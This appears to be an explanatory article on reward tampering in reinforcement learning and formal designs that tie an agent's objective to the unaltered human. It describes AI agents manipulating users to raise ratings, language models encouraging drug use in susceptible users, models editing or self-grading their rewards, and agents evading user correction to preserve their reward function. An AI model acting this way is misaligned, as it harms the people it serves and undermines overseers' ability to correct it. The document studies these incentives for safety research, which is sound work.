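# Formal designs that tie an AI agent's objective to the unaltered human

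## How an agent can gain by changing the person it serves

In reinforcement learning, an AI program called the agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. A chess program can take its reward from the rules of chess. An assistant, a tutor or a news feed has no such rules, so its designers often have people supply the reward, either by rating what the agent does or by providing ratings to train a scoring model. The agent can then earn a high score by doing work the person likes, or by changing the person so that they like the work it does.

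Since the 2000s, researchers have proposed several formal designs that aim to keep an agent from gaining by tampering with the source of its reward, whether that source is a program or a person. When the source is a person, the designs tie the agent's objective to the unaltered human, meaning the person as they are, or would be, without improper influence by the agent. The designs define "unaltered" in quite different ways, but all of them depend on an account of what the agent optimizes and a test for which events it could gain by causing.

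### The reward an agent gets and the reward its designers meant

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the next state follows with a probability that depends only on the current state and that action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule that picks the agent's actions from what it has observed, and a standard reinforcement learning agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The state can be as simple as the position of the dirt and furniture for a robot vacuum cleaner, but it has to include the people when an agent deals with people.

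Textbook treatments assume that the designer has chosen the rewards so that collecting them amounts to doing the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption and distinguishes two reward functions. The intended reward function, Θ∗, encourages the task the designers had in mind. The implemented reward function, Θₜ, is whatever process produces the agent's reward at time t, which could be a program on a nearby computer, a model trained on ratings, or a person with a feedback form. In state Sₜ the agent receives R(Sₜ; Θₜ), while its designers wanted it to pursue R(Sₜ; Θ∗). The subscript t on Θₜ indicates that the implemented function can change over time, and the agent's own actions may be among the causes.

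*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) gives a simple example of the gap between intended and implemented reward. It describes a language model that outputs an answer and a grade for it between 0 and 1. The reward is meant to be the quality of the answer, but it is implemented as the grade. The model can therefore get a reward of 1 by writing nonsense and giving itself full marks, which is more than it would get by honestly grading an imperfect answer.

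The two rewards can also diverge without any interference in the scoring. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) placed language models in small grid puzzles where the agent sees one reward and the experimenters track a hidden one that reflects the intended behaviour. In a puzzle with a shortcut through a hazardous region, GPT-5-mini took the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present, and averaged 28.09 on the reward it saw against 13.39 on the hidden one. The model exploited a gap in the reward function without altering the function. Everitt and colleagues use the term reward tampering only for improper influence on the scoring process itself, which includes the scoring rule, the feedback that trains the rule, and the information the rule receives.

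### Ann and her assistant

Each design will be tested on the following case, which the author made up for illustration. An assistant serves Ann. It acts once, Ann then rates the action from 0 to 1, and her rating is its reward. The assistant can work well (W) or alter her (M), for instance by making her so dependent on it that whatever it does delights her.

| | Rating from Ann as she is | Rating from Ann after M |
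|---|---|---|
| The assistant works well (W) | 0.7 | does not arise |
| The assistant alters her (M) | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Judged by Ann's present preferences, W is much better than M, 0.7 against 0.2. But if the assistant chooses M, Ann is altered before she fills in the form, and she then gives a rating of 1.0. An agent that maximizes the ratings it receives therefore compares 0.7 with 1.0 and picks M.

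The assistant does not need to be sure that M will work. Suppose M works with probability p and otherwise leaves Ann as she was, annoyed and giving a rating of 0.2. The expected rating for M is then 0.2 + 0.8p, which exceeds 0.7 when p is greater than 0.625. The assistant also does not need malice or a theory of Ann's psychology, because a training process that tries both options and keeps whichever scores better will end up at M too.

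The literature describes cases similar to Ann's. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses an automated personal assistant that gets its user hooked on addictive games. This makes the user's preferences easier to predict and therefore easier to satisfy, so the assistant gets higher ratings. The user might not have endorsed this at the start.

Everitt and colleagues' 2021 remark that reinforcement learning agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering is now dated. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or theft in users who would reward it for that. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, it learned to identify them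 and behave properly with everyone else.

Most of this exploits a weakness the user already has, so it differs somewhat from what happens to Ann. The closest match is a setting where the user is wavering about something harmful, such as trying a first cigarette. The chatbot plays down the risks, the user goes ahead and enjoys it, and the later ratings rise. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic, and the users in all their experiments were other language models. Training can therefore produce an agent that gains by changing the user when such a change is possible, but experiments with simulated users can't show how often it is possible with real people.

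There is less evidence of models rewriting a scoring program. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which language models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks went on to edit their own reward functions. They did so in fewer than 1% of held-out trials, and the training conditions may not arise naturally.

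### Causal influence diagrams

Arithmetic settles Ann's case because there are two actions and all the numbers are on the table. For a real system nobody has the numbers. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, work out how much one can conclude from the causal structure alone, that is, from knowing what can affect what. Their tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph with these parts:

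- A decision node, drawn as a square, stands for something the agent chooses.
- A utility node, drawn as a diamond, stands for a quantity the agent optimizes. If there are several, the agent maximizes their expected sum.
- A chance node, drawn as a circle, stands for anything else that can vary, such as the weather, the state of a task or a person's opinions.
- A solid arrow into a circle or a diamond means that one thing can causally influence another.
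- A dotted arrow into a square is an information link. It marks what the agent knows when it chooses, and the policy can depend on nothing else.

The arrows never form a loop. Each circle and diamond also has a separately specified probability distribution, which depends on the values of the nodes with arrows into it.

In a diagram of Ann's case, a square D on the left represents the assistant's choice between W and M. Solid arrows run from D to a circle T, the state in which the assistant leaves Ann's task, and to a circle V₁, Ann's standards when she rates. Both T and V₁ have arrows into a diamond R, her rating. A circle V₀ represents Ann's standards before the assistant acts. A solid arrow runs from V₀ to V₁ because people's standards mostly persist, and a dotted arrow runs from V₀ to D if the assistant knows her initial standards.

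An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the quantity it optimizes. Causes travel only in the direction of the arrows, so influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility. In the drawing, D → T → R is such a path, and it is the one Ann would want the assistant to use. D → V₁ → R is another, and it runs through Ann herself. V₀ is on no such path, so although the assistant would benefit if Ann had always been easy to please, it cannot bring that about.

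The condition needs both ability and gain. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that an earlier definition considered only gain. Under that definition, a chess program had an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if the program could do nothing to cause the resignation.

One repair is to make R depend on V₀ instead of V₁, which removes the path through Ann's later standards from the diagram. Several of the formal designs essentially make this change. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The system can raise clicks by shifting the user's opinions (emotional users may be more predictable). Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, so that shifting opinions earns nothing.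 They add that the predictions must be about the original user and must not already include the effect of earlier posts on that user.

### What the test can and cannot establish

The precise notion behind the rule is the instrumental control incentive, which can be computed from Ann's numbers. The assistant's best option is M, which earns a rating of 1.0. Suppose the assistant still chooses M, but Ann's standards (V₁) alone take the value they would have had under W. The unaltered Ann would rate M at 0.2. This substitution changes the utility from 1.0 to 0.2, so the assistant's influence on V₁ is part of how it gets its score. In general, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some substitution of this sort changes the expected utility.

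A missing path rules out an incentive. If no directed path leads from D to X, then X is the same whatever the agent does, and the substitution changes nothing. If no directed path leads from X to a utility, then X may change without affecting the utility. In both cases the two quantities are equal for every possible choice of probabilities, so one can use a diagram to prove that an incentive is absent without measuring anything.

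A path from D through V₁ to R shows only that an incentive is possible, because an arrow means that one thing *can* depend on another. Suppose M changed Ann's taste in music but left her ratings at 0.7 and 0.2. The diagram would still contain the path D → V₁ → R, but the assistant would gain nothing by altering her. Everitt and colleagues prove that for any diagram with such a path, there are probabilities under which the incentive exists. They say that the diagram "admits" the incentive, while a particular model with all its numbers "has" it. Carey (2024) states in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that, for single decisions, the test rules out an incentive whenever the diagram's structure alone is enough to rule it out.

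Even a full list of rewards and probabilities may not determine what the agent does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that earns a reward of 1 if the user keeps watching. It can show something the user likes or something addictive, and either one always keeps the user watching. Both policies are therefore optimal, and the objective gives the system no reason to prefer or avoid manipulation.

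The test also does not cover side effects. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still have wanted the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were going to get the money anyway. Destroying the car was therefore not his purpose, and in a diagram only the money lies on a path from his decision to his utility. If R depended only on V₀, no such path would run through Ann's later standards, but an assistant could still change her as a side effect, and she might end up a different person.

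A further rule covers nodes that reach the utility only by way of the agent's own later choices. Suppose that the assistant may ask Ann a question before it acts, that the question leaves her standards alone, and that her answer affects the rating only through what the assistant then decides to do. In that case it gains nothing by steering her towards one answer or another for its own sake. Its only instrumental goal for the answer is to make it more informative about something else, such as what she likes. (Being questioned can of course be unpleasant, and the rule does not put a limit on the questioning.)

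Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. The theorem covers only a single decision, though choosing one policy for a whole Markov decision process counts as one. It doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and the method works less well where causal relations change over time. Using it also requires knowing the causal structure, which is easier for the parts that designers build than for Ann's mind. Researchers still use it. *MONA* (2025) applies the same theorem to compare ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, with a training method that confines the incentive to the current step.

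### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna test each design in their 2021 paper on one small gridworld, a board on which an agent moves from square to square. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The intended task is to bring diamonds, and not rocks, to a goal area. What makes the board unusual is that the scoring rule lies on it. Two squares hold two reward parameters, and at each time step the agent receives

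Rₜ = Θ(diamond) × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ(rock) × (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and flips whenever the agent stands on its square. When the agent visits a separate user square, the user sets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. This correction is needed because the implemented function initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds.

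An optimal standard reinforcement learning agent uses the parameter squares to set both values to +1 and then collects everything, which is neither what the user wants nor what the faulty initial rule rewards. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives 2 per time step, while the intended function would give it 0. The diagram for this world has the same shape as Ann's. The designers had in mind the path from the agent's action through the later state of the board to the reward, but another path runs from the action through the later reward parameters to the reward.

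Everitt and colleagues conclude from this that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function. They say only "may" because a diagram can't establish more than that. They also note that the agent has nothing to gain by changing the function if it already gives the maximum reward in every state.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter ran the experiment on a variant of the board in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. In this variant, the rule is a word that the agent can push around. The rule correctly rewards diamonds at the start, and the board has more rocks than diamonds. A standard learner quickly learned that it could get more reward by tampering with the rule. It earned a lot of reward but did badly at collecting diamonds.

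### Saying which part of the world keeps the score

Tampering can be defined only after someone specifies which part of the world is the implemented reward function and which ways of influencing it are legitimate. A plain Markov decision process has no such labels. It treats the parameter squares as part of the state, like any other squares, so an agent that steps on one and then gathers every object in reach has simply found the best policy. Everitt and colleagues accept this consequence.

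They use "intended-RF conditions" (RF for reward function) to determine which influence on the reward function is acceptable. Designers assume, often without saying so, that these conditions will hold while the agent runs, and that as long as they do, the implemented function will eventually match the intended one. An agent tampers if it influences the implemented function by causing one of the conditions to fail. Formally, the conditions are a subset of all state-action pairs. On the board, the two conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not visit the parameter squares.

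These conditions differ from the simpler idea that tampering means changing the reward function. An agent that visits the user changes the function, as it should. An agent that takes a detour around the user tampers even though it leaves both parameters unchanged, because it avoids a correction that the designers were counting on.

One sentence is enough to state the conditions for a board with a few squares, but stating them for people is much harder. Kumar and colleagues concede that tampering is tricky to define precisely, even where intuitions about particular cases are clear. Their formal version of the personal assistant defines the true reward as the user's satisfaction according to idealized preferences, as they stood before any manipulation. This target is sensible, but it assumes that someone can already tell manipulation from other kinds of influence.

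Ann's case was simple only because the story labelled M. The scoring process might be her judgement alone, or it might also include the form and software that carry her rating to the assistant, where the feedback could also be corrupted. Showing her a faked result would leave her standards intact but corrupt the evidence she applies them to. If the assistant does W and then truthfully explains a difficulty it had to work around, and Ann therefore gives 0.8 instead of 0.7, it has gained by changing her standards. In the diagram, this explanation and the dependence that M creates both follow the path D → V₁ → R, so someone has to supply a condition that permits the explanation and forbids the dependence.

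## Judging the future by the present reward function

The oldest of the designs removes the incentive for both permitted and forbidden influence on Ann, without trying to tell them apart. The agent still predicts what each plan would do to the world, including Ann, but it scores the prediction with the reward function in force when it chooses. A plan that would leave her delighted with anything therefore gets only the score her present standards give it. Everitt and colleagues (2021) call this current-reward-function optimization.

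### From Gödel machines to a theorem

The idea comes from research on programs that can rewrite themselves. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that may replace any part of its own code once it has proved that the replacement brings higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. He argued that before such a machine could swap its utility function for a bogus one that promises huge rewards, it would have to prove the swap useful according to its current utility function.

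This rule protects the function but not its inputs. Schmidhuber's standard example of a utility is the expected sum of incoming rewards, and he notes that some environments give the most reward for repeating one pleasure-giving action forever, so the machine may delete most of its own software. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, also warn that an agent that relies on proofs to reason about its successors may approve obviously bad changes or fail to approve obviously good ones.

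Later writers used the same rule of judgement without the proofs. In 2011 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described the Simpleton Gambit, which offers an agent maximal utility if it agrees to become a simpleton that takes the same default action forever. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch works out which agents would accept. An agent that judges everything by the utility function it will have at the end always accepts. An agent that judges each moment by the function it has at that moment accepts if the promised utility outweighs the immediate loss. A commenter on Heinisch's post added an agent that judges the future by its present function while knowing that it will later act on a different one. This agent declines because a simpleton would do badly at what it now values.

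Daniel Dewey, also in 2011, contrasted agents that maximize a reward signal with "observation-utility maximizers", which apply their own utility function to their history of actions and observations. He also described agents that learn which function to apply. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) remark that a reinforcement learner works against every strategy for keeping it away from its reward signal, whereas observation-utility agents don't have this problem. They add that an observation-utility agent could still be motivated to drug people if that made its job easier. Some writers call protecting the utility function the easy problem of wireheading, and protecting the people who specify it the hard problem.

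Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the idea into theorems. In their model an action has two parts, something the agent does in the world and a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can make any such change at any time, and it knows which change it is making. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less by a factor γ per step, so the best conceivable total is 1/(1 − γ). They compare three agents:

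- The hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the function it will have then. It does best by adopting a function that returns 1 whatever happens, which guarantees the maximum total. After that it may do anything at all in the world.
- The ignorant agent scores the future by its current function, but predicts its later actions as if a change to itself could not affect them. Changing itself makes no difference to the value it computes, so it may wreck itself by accident.
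- The realistic agent also scores the future by its current function, and it correctly predicts that a changed function would lead to changed actions.

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic calculation. However the agent later modifies itself, its actions are as good as those of the initial policy, judged by the initial utility function. In the proof, a rewrite that would lead to a worse action after some observation lowers the value of the action that makes the rewrite, so an optimal agent does not take it. The paper concludes that the possibility of self-modification is "harmless if and only if" the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates the future with its current utility function.

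Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only when that is a strict improvement. The 2016 theorem drops this condition and covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. But the theorem holds only along the course of events that the agent's own choices produce, so a modified agent might act badly in situations it should never reach.

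The paper illustrates this with a chess program that plays through a text interface. A bug lets the program type a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. The hedonistic version types the command. The realistic version does not, because a future self that assigned every position the same utility would lose games. But Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem does not rule out the program hacking the chessboard software so that it reports wins. They also call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", since performance is measured by the same initial utility function that the agent tries to maximize.

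### One subscript

At time k, a standard reinforcement learning agent picks the policy with the highest expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), summed from t = k + 1 to the last step m.

A current-reward-function agent maximizes the expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), summed over the same steps.

The two agents differ only in the subscript on Θ. The standard agent scores the state at time t by the function in force at that time, which its own actions may have changed. The other agent simulates the states that each policy would lead to and scores them all by Θₖ, which it cannot influence because Θₖ was in place before it chose.

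In Ann's case, Θₖ represents her standards before the assistant acts. Working well still scores 0.7. The assistant correctly predicts that Ann would hand in a rating of 1.0 if it altered her, but it scores that outcome by her present standards and gets 0.2, so it chooses to work well. The odds of successfully altering her no longer matter, because the attempt is worth 0.2 whether it succeeds or fails. In the diagram, R now depends on V₀ instead of V₁.

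An advantage of this design is that nobody has to define manipulation, list forbidden acts or set a penalty for them. Everitt and Filan's theorem does not require the utility function to punish self-modification either, so the agent can still make useful changes to itself, such as faster code. The protection also lasts as the agent becomes more capable. A cleverer assistant would predict the altered Ann's delight more accurately, but her delight would still add no reward. Everitt and colleagues contrast this with isolating or encrypting the reward process, which they do not expect to stop a sufficiently capable agent.

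The design also removes the assistant's incentive to persuade Ann honestly, along with its incentive to make her dependent. When the assistant truthfully explained a difficulty, Ann's rating for good work rose from 0.7 to 0.8. But the design uses her standards from before the explanation, under which the work is worth 0.7 either way, so the assistant gains nothing by explaining.

In practice, the agent also needs a function that can score futures that have not happened, so it cannot rely on a form that Ann fills in afterwards. Someone has to write down her standards or fit a model to her past ratings. Θₖ is then a stored object, and the design uses whatever it contains.

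### Planning for a change of function

Since the agent reads a new Θₖ at every step, its aims can shift mid-task. On the board of rocks and diamonds, it may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after the user has corrected its parameters, remove the rocks to make room for diamonds. This behaviour is time-inconsistent, because a plan that was best under the earlier reward function is no longer best under the later one.

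In a small game described in the comments on Heinisch's post, an agent sends a letter, A or B, and later sends another. Its utility function gives 10 for AA, −1 for AB, 0 for BA and 1 for BB. Between the two moves, a program swaps the values of AA and AB, so the agent then prefers AB.

An agent that ignores the coming change sends A, expecting to follow it with another A for 10. But by then its function has changed, so it sends B. The result, AB, is worth −1 by its original function. An agent that takes the change into account sees that B will come second whatever it does, so it sends B first and gets 1. It would do better still to stop the program from running. It could then get 10, so preventing the change is worth up to 9 units to it.

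Everitt and colleagues call agents that plan in these two ways time-inconsistency-considering and time-inconsistency-ignoring. The considering agent is the realistic agent of 2016 under a new name. It has to work backwards from the last step, finding what each later version of itself would do under each possible reward function. The ignoring agent plans as if it would choose all its later actions by its current reward function, so it doesn't need to predict later ones. Everitt and colleagues take the idea of the ignoring agent from Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's work on agents that people can safely interrupt.

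On the board, where the initial function wrongly rewards rocks, the agents behave as follows:

| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects its later actions to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | each later function | each later function | sets both parameters to +1, collects everything |
| Considering | the present function | each later function | avoids the user and the parameter squares, gathers rocks |
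| Ignoring | the present function | the present function | lets the user correct it, gathers diamonds |

The considering agent avoids the user for the same reason that the letter-sending agent would stop the program. If the user corrects it, its later self will collect diamonds, which is a loss under its present reward function. In the causal influence diagram, each time step has its own decision-maker with its own utility, and the first action affects reward through the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R. The first action influences the next reward function, which governs the next action, which changes the state that determines the first decision-maker's utility.

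For the ignoring agent, the link from Θ₂ to A₂ is missing. It has no reason to make a detour around the user, so it receives the correction and does the intended task. But it is also indifferent to damage, and would have had no reason to walk around a parameter square on its shortest route. The 2016 paper describes this risk in ignorant agents, which have the same combination of present function and present policy.

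The papers therefore lean different ways. The theorem of 2016 favours the agent that protects its function, and calls its modifications harmless because the initial function is the measure of harm. Everitt and Filan's paper acknowledges the cost: if the designers specified that function wrongly and want to change it, the agent will resist. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues make the choice depend on whether it matters more to guard the function against accidents or to let the user change it. The ignoring agent is simpler to write down, but it optimizes a hypothetical future, which may restrict how one can train it. (Some common learning algorithms may ignore such changes without anyone having designed them to.)

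### Three missing arrows

The argument about the considering agent relies on three assumptions about the reward function, each of which removes an arrow from the diagram. The 2016 paper grouped them as "modification independence".

1. The function is *private*. It has no direct effect on the state of the world, so there is no arrow from Θₜ to any state. It can matter only through the actions that the agent chooses.
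2. The function is *uninformative*. Once one knows the present state and action, knowing the reward functions so far does not help to predict the next state. This removes the arrow from the intended function Θ∗ to the states. With that arrow in place, a correction from the user would also carry news about what the world is going to do.
3. The function is *state-based*. When Θₖ scores the situation at some other time t, it looks at the state Sₜ and not at the reward function in force then. This removes the arrow from Θₜ to the reward that the agent of time k assigns to time t.

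Everitt and colleagues' second claim is that, under all three assumptions, a considering agent's only possible instrumental goal for its reward function is to preserve it. Θ₂ can still affect the first agent's score, but only through the next action, and that score is highest when the next agent uses the same function to choose the action. Preserving the function here means keeping later choices optimal by the earlier function, though the code itself may change.

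Their third, stronger claim is that an ignoring agent has no instrumental goal at all to influence its reward function if the function is private and state-based. This claim does not need the second assumption, because the agent plans as if its later selves would never look at their reward functions and so could learn nothing from them.

Each assumption can fail. The agent's reward function is not private if other parties can inspect it, and the agent may then gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user's reaction to a tampered function would reveal something useful about the world, a considering agent may tamper to learn it. The third assumption fails if the function rewards the agent for having an easily satisfied reward function, since the agent could then raise its score under the present function by making its later one easier to satisfy.

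### When Θ is a person's values

Privacy is a reasonable assumption for a program on a nearby computer that takes in a description of the world and sends a number to the agent, because engineers can make sure nothing else reads the number. A person's values are different because people act on them. Ann's standards determine how she fills in a form, but also what she buys, whom she hires and when she tells the assistant to stop. If Θ stands for her values, there is therefore an arrow from Θ to the state of the world.

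Suppose the task is to restore Ann's house, and Ann controls the budget. Unaltered, she would release a moderate sum, and good work with that sum is worth 0.7 by her present standards. Altering her was worth 0.2. But suppose an altered Ann, obsessed with the project, would put all her savings into the house, and the extra money would improve the result by 0.6 on her present standards. Altering her is then worth 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, compared with 0.7 for leaving her alone. If the attempt succeeds only with probability p, it is worth 0.2 + 0.6p, which exceeds 0.7 when p is above about 0.83.

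The assistant follows the design exactly. It ignores the altered Ann's ratings and scores the house by V₀. It alters her because of how she will then spend her money, which affects its reward along the path D → V₁ → S → R, where S is the state of the house. Switching to the ignoring variant does not prevent this, because that agent disregards changes to its own later objective but still predicts Ann's spending as part of the world.

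The score of 0.8 could be taken to mean that the present Ann prefers the whole outcome and has no complaint, but only if Θₖ covers nearly everything she cares about. A model fitted to her ratings of building work may not reflect how much she values her savings or her independence. Many people would also object to being altered without their consent, even if they liked the house, but a function that scores states can account for how a state came about only if the state contains a record of it.

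*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a case without such gaps, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he became a poet, he would be averse to the life. Under his initial values, the assistant's best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate every further step at −10.

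Carroll and colleagues model a person's state of mind as a parameter θ that the AI can influence. They cite Everitt and colleagues' paper as an implicit example of what they call the initial reward objective, which scores every step by θ₀, the person's initial state of mind. They conclude that this objective removes only the "direct" incentives to influence the person. The AI no longer gains anything by altering Derek to win his approval, but it still has an incentive to alter him if his ambition requires him to change.

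The match with the 2021 design is inexact because a current-reward-function agent rereads Θ at each step. If the poet's complaints reached the stored function, an ignoring assistant would start helping him quit poetry. A considering assistant would have a reason to keep the complaints from reaching it.

Letting Θ stand for the stored model of Ann's values, and counting Ann herself as part of the state, restores privacy. The proofs then go through, but they protect the model rather than Ann. The assistant has no reason to edit the model, but Ann is now, like the rocks and diamonds, something it may move around to raise the score. *Value learners & wireheading*, a blog post on Dewey's agents, proposes a useful test for such cases: if the AI had a magic button that could rewrite human brains, would pressing it have positive expected utility? A current-reward-function agent would gain nothing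 from the rewritten people's ratings, but it might gain a good deal from their behaviour.

### What the stored function has to get right

The design holds fixed whatever is in Θₖ, whether or not it is correct. It can be said to serve the unaltered Ann only if the function stored at time k describes her as she is without improper influence, and does so for every situation the agent's plans might bring about. Neither the 2016 theorem nor the 2021 claims establish this. Everitt and colleagues say that their design principles leave open how to specify a good reward function. Everitt and Filan's paper also acknowledges that safety against self-modification is little consolation if the original utility function is bad.

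The present Ann is the unaltered Ann only if nobody has altered her yet. Suppose an earlier assistant made her dependent, and the designers then fitted a reward model to her new ratings. A new assistant would read a Θₖ that gives 1.0 to conduct she would once have rated 0.2. It would judge every plan by that standard and, if it is the considering kind, have an incentive to preserve it.

Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In their example, an AI can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. If Bob starts out uninterested, an agent that judges outcomes by his initial values leaves him alone. If he starts out as a believer, the same agent keeps feeding him conspiracy theories, and if he happens to drop the belief, it draws him back in. Refitting the reward model periodically may not help, because Bob the believer will keep saying he wants more.

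Ordinary mistakes in a reward function persist in a similar way. The considering agent on the board gathers rocks to the end because its initial reward function rewarded them. If an agent is realistic in the 2016 paper's sense, and its designers meant it to improve its utility function by learning, it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

The ignoring agent accepts correction but has no incentive to seek it. *Value learners & wireheading* describes a drone that must deliver a sandwich to you at home or at work but does not know where you are. Suppose both places are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and asking where you are reduces the value by 0.1. The drone's present function assigns 0.5 to either destination. By that function, asking first is worth only 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the drone does not ask, although asking would raise the true expected value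 from 0.5 to 0.9. To account for this benefit, it would have to judge the delivery by what it will know after asking, as Dewey's value learner does.

Everitt and colleagues write that their assumptions may not be fully satisfied in many contexts, that the assumptions would be easy to miss without careful causal modelling, and that knowing them permits informed judgement case by case. This is a good answer for a stored reward function, because an engineer can check which processes read the file and block any that should not. An engineer cannot do the same for a person, because a person's values always affect the world.

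Tasks differ in how much of the score depends on the human's decisions. If an assistant corrects the commas in Ann's letters, hardly anything she decides will affect whether the commas are right, so altering her would gain it almost nothing by her present standards. An assistant that manages her household is scored on results that depend on her decisions at almost every point. The diagram is the same for both, so the judgement that Everitt and colleagues ask for has to come from estimates of how differently a changed Ann would act and how much that difference would raise the score under the present reward function.

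## Computing utility from the agent's model of the world

An agent that judges every plan by its present reward function still depends on its sensors to learn the state of the world. If the reward function takes its input from the same sensors, the agent can feed it false readings without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

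They call this RF-input tampering. A reward function relies on a relationship between what it observes and the features of the world that matter for the task. This relationship may vary a little, as it does whenever a robot turns its head. The agent tampers when it pushes the relationship outside the range the designers intended. The definition has to mention the features that matter because a camera with a photograph taped over the lens still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relationship to the world as a whole hasn't changed.

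In one version of the board of rocks and diamonds, the agent sees only four nearby squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. Two special squares add a fake diamond or a fake rock to its view, and the fakes stay in its view as it moves. The agent gets the most reward by filling its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. For such cases, Bill Hibbard proposes computing the agent's utility from its model of the world instead of from its observations.

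### The delusion box

Hibbard was responding to a 2011 thought experiment by Ring and Orseau. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, they imagine a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. Each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary action in the world with a short program for the box to run. The box applies this program to the observation coming from the world and passes the result to the agent. At the start, the program changes nothing.

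Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that seeks reward will use the box to set its reward to 1, the maximum. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. If it uses the box, it expects at least P. If it doesn't, it expects at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes it would earn the maximum reward if there were no box. The agent therefore expects more from using the box whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If Ann's assistant earns an average of 0.7 for good work, this threshold is 1/1.3, or about 0.77. An agent that explores a world containing a box can become confident enough that the box exists to pass the threshold.

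Researchers call this kind of behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a bar to stimulate the reward centres of their own brains. Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not prevent it, because the box does not change the utility function.

Ring and Orseau also consider three other agents. One has a goal that it recognizes from its observations, and it uses the box to produce those observations. Another seeks correct predictions, and it uses the box to display something easy to predict. To do this, both must replace their observations of the world, whereas the reward-seeker can overwrite its reward and leave its other observations intact. Only the third, which seeks surprising observations, mostly avoids the box, because it learns little from the output of a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that this agent may be the best basis for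 general AI. Hibbard objects that its utility function is too specialized for the variety of tasks that people will want agents to do.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* proves a related result for agents that act over many steps. If a tampering action is always available and always earns 1, and no honest action can earn more than some r below 1, then tampering beats honest work by at least 1 − r, however heavily the agent discounts the future. The paper also tests the incentive by training small language models on grades they give themselves. On a summarizing task, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 for a version trained on outside grades. The model's grades for itself exceeded its accuracy by 0.92 when they were the reward, and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on training.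 Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the incentive added the rest.

### From history to model to utility

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard begins with the example of his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are in the kitchen, resting and reasonably happy. He cares about their happiness and judges it by his mental model of the house. When he watches a film, he sees things that aren't real, but he knows it is a film and doesn't change his beliefs about the real world. He proposes that AI agents also judge outcomes by their model of the world, in two steps.

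First, the agent infers a model of its environment from its history h, the record of its actions and observations so far. The model is a program q that may include chance events. The agent picks the program with the highest value of P(h | q) × ρ(q), where P(h | q) is the probability that the program would have produced those observations in response to those actions, and ρ(q) is a prior probability that is larger for shorter programs. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 produces the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

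Second, the agent computes utility from the internal states of the program it picked. The history usually leaves several sequences of internal states possible, so the agent averages over them:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z).

Here z is one possible sequence of internal states, P(z | h, q) is its probability given the history, and u(h, z) is the utility the designer's function assigns to the pair.

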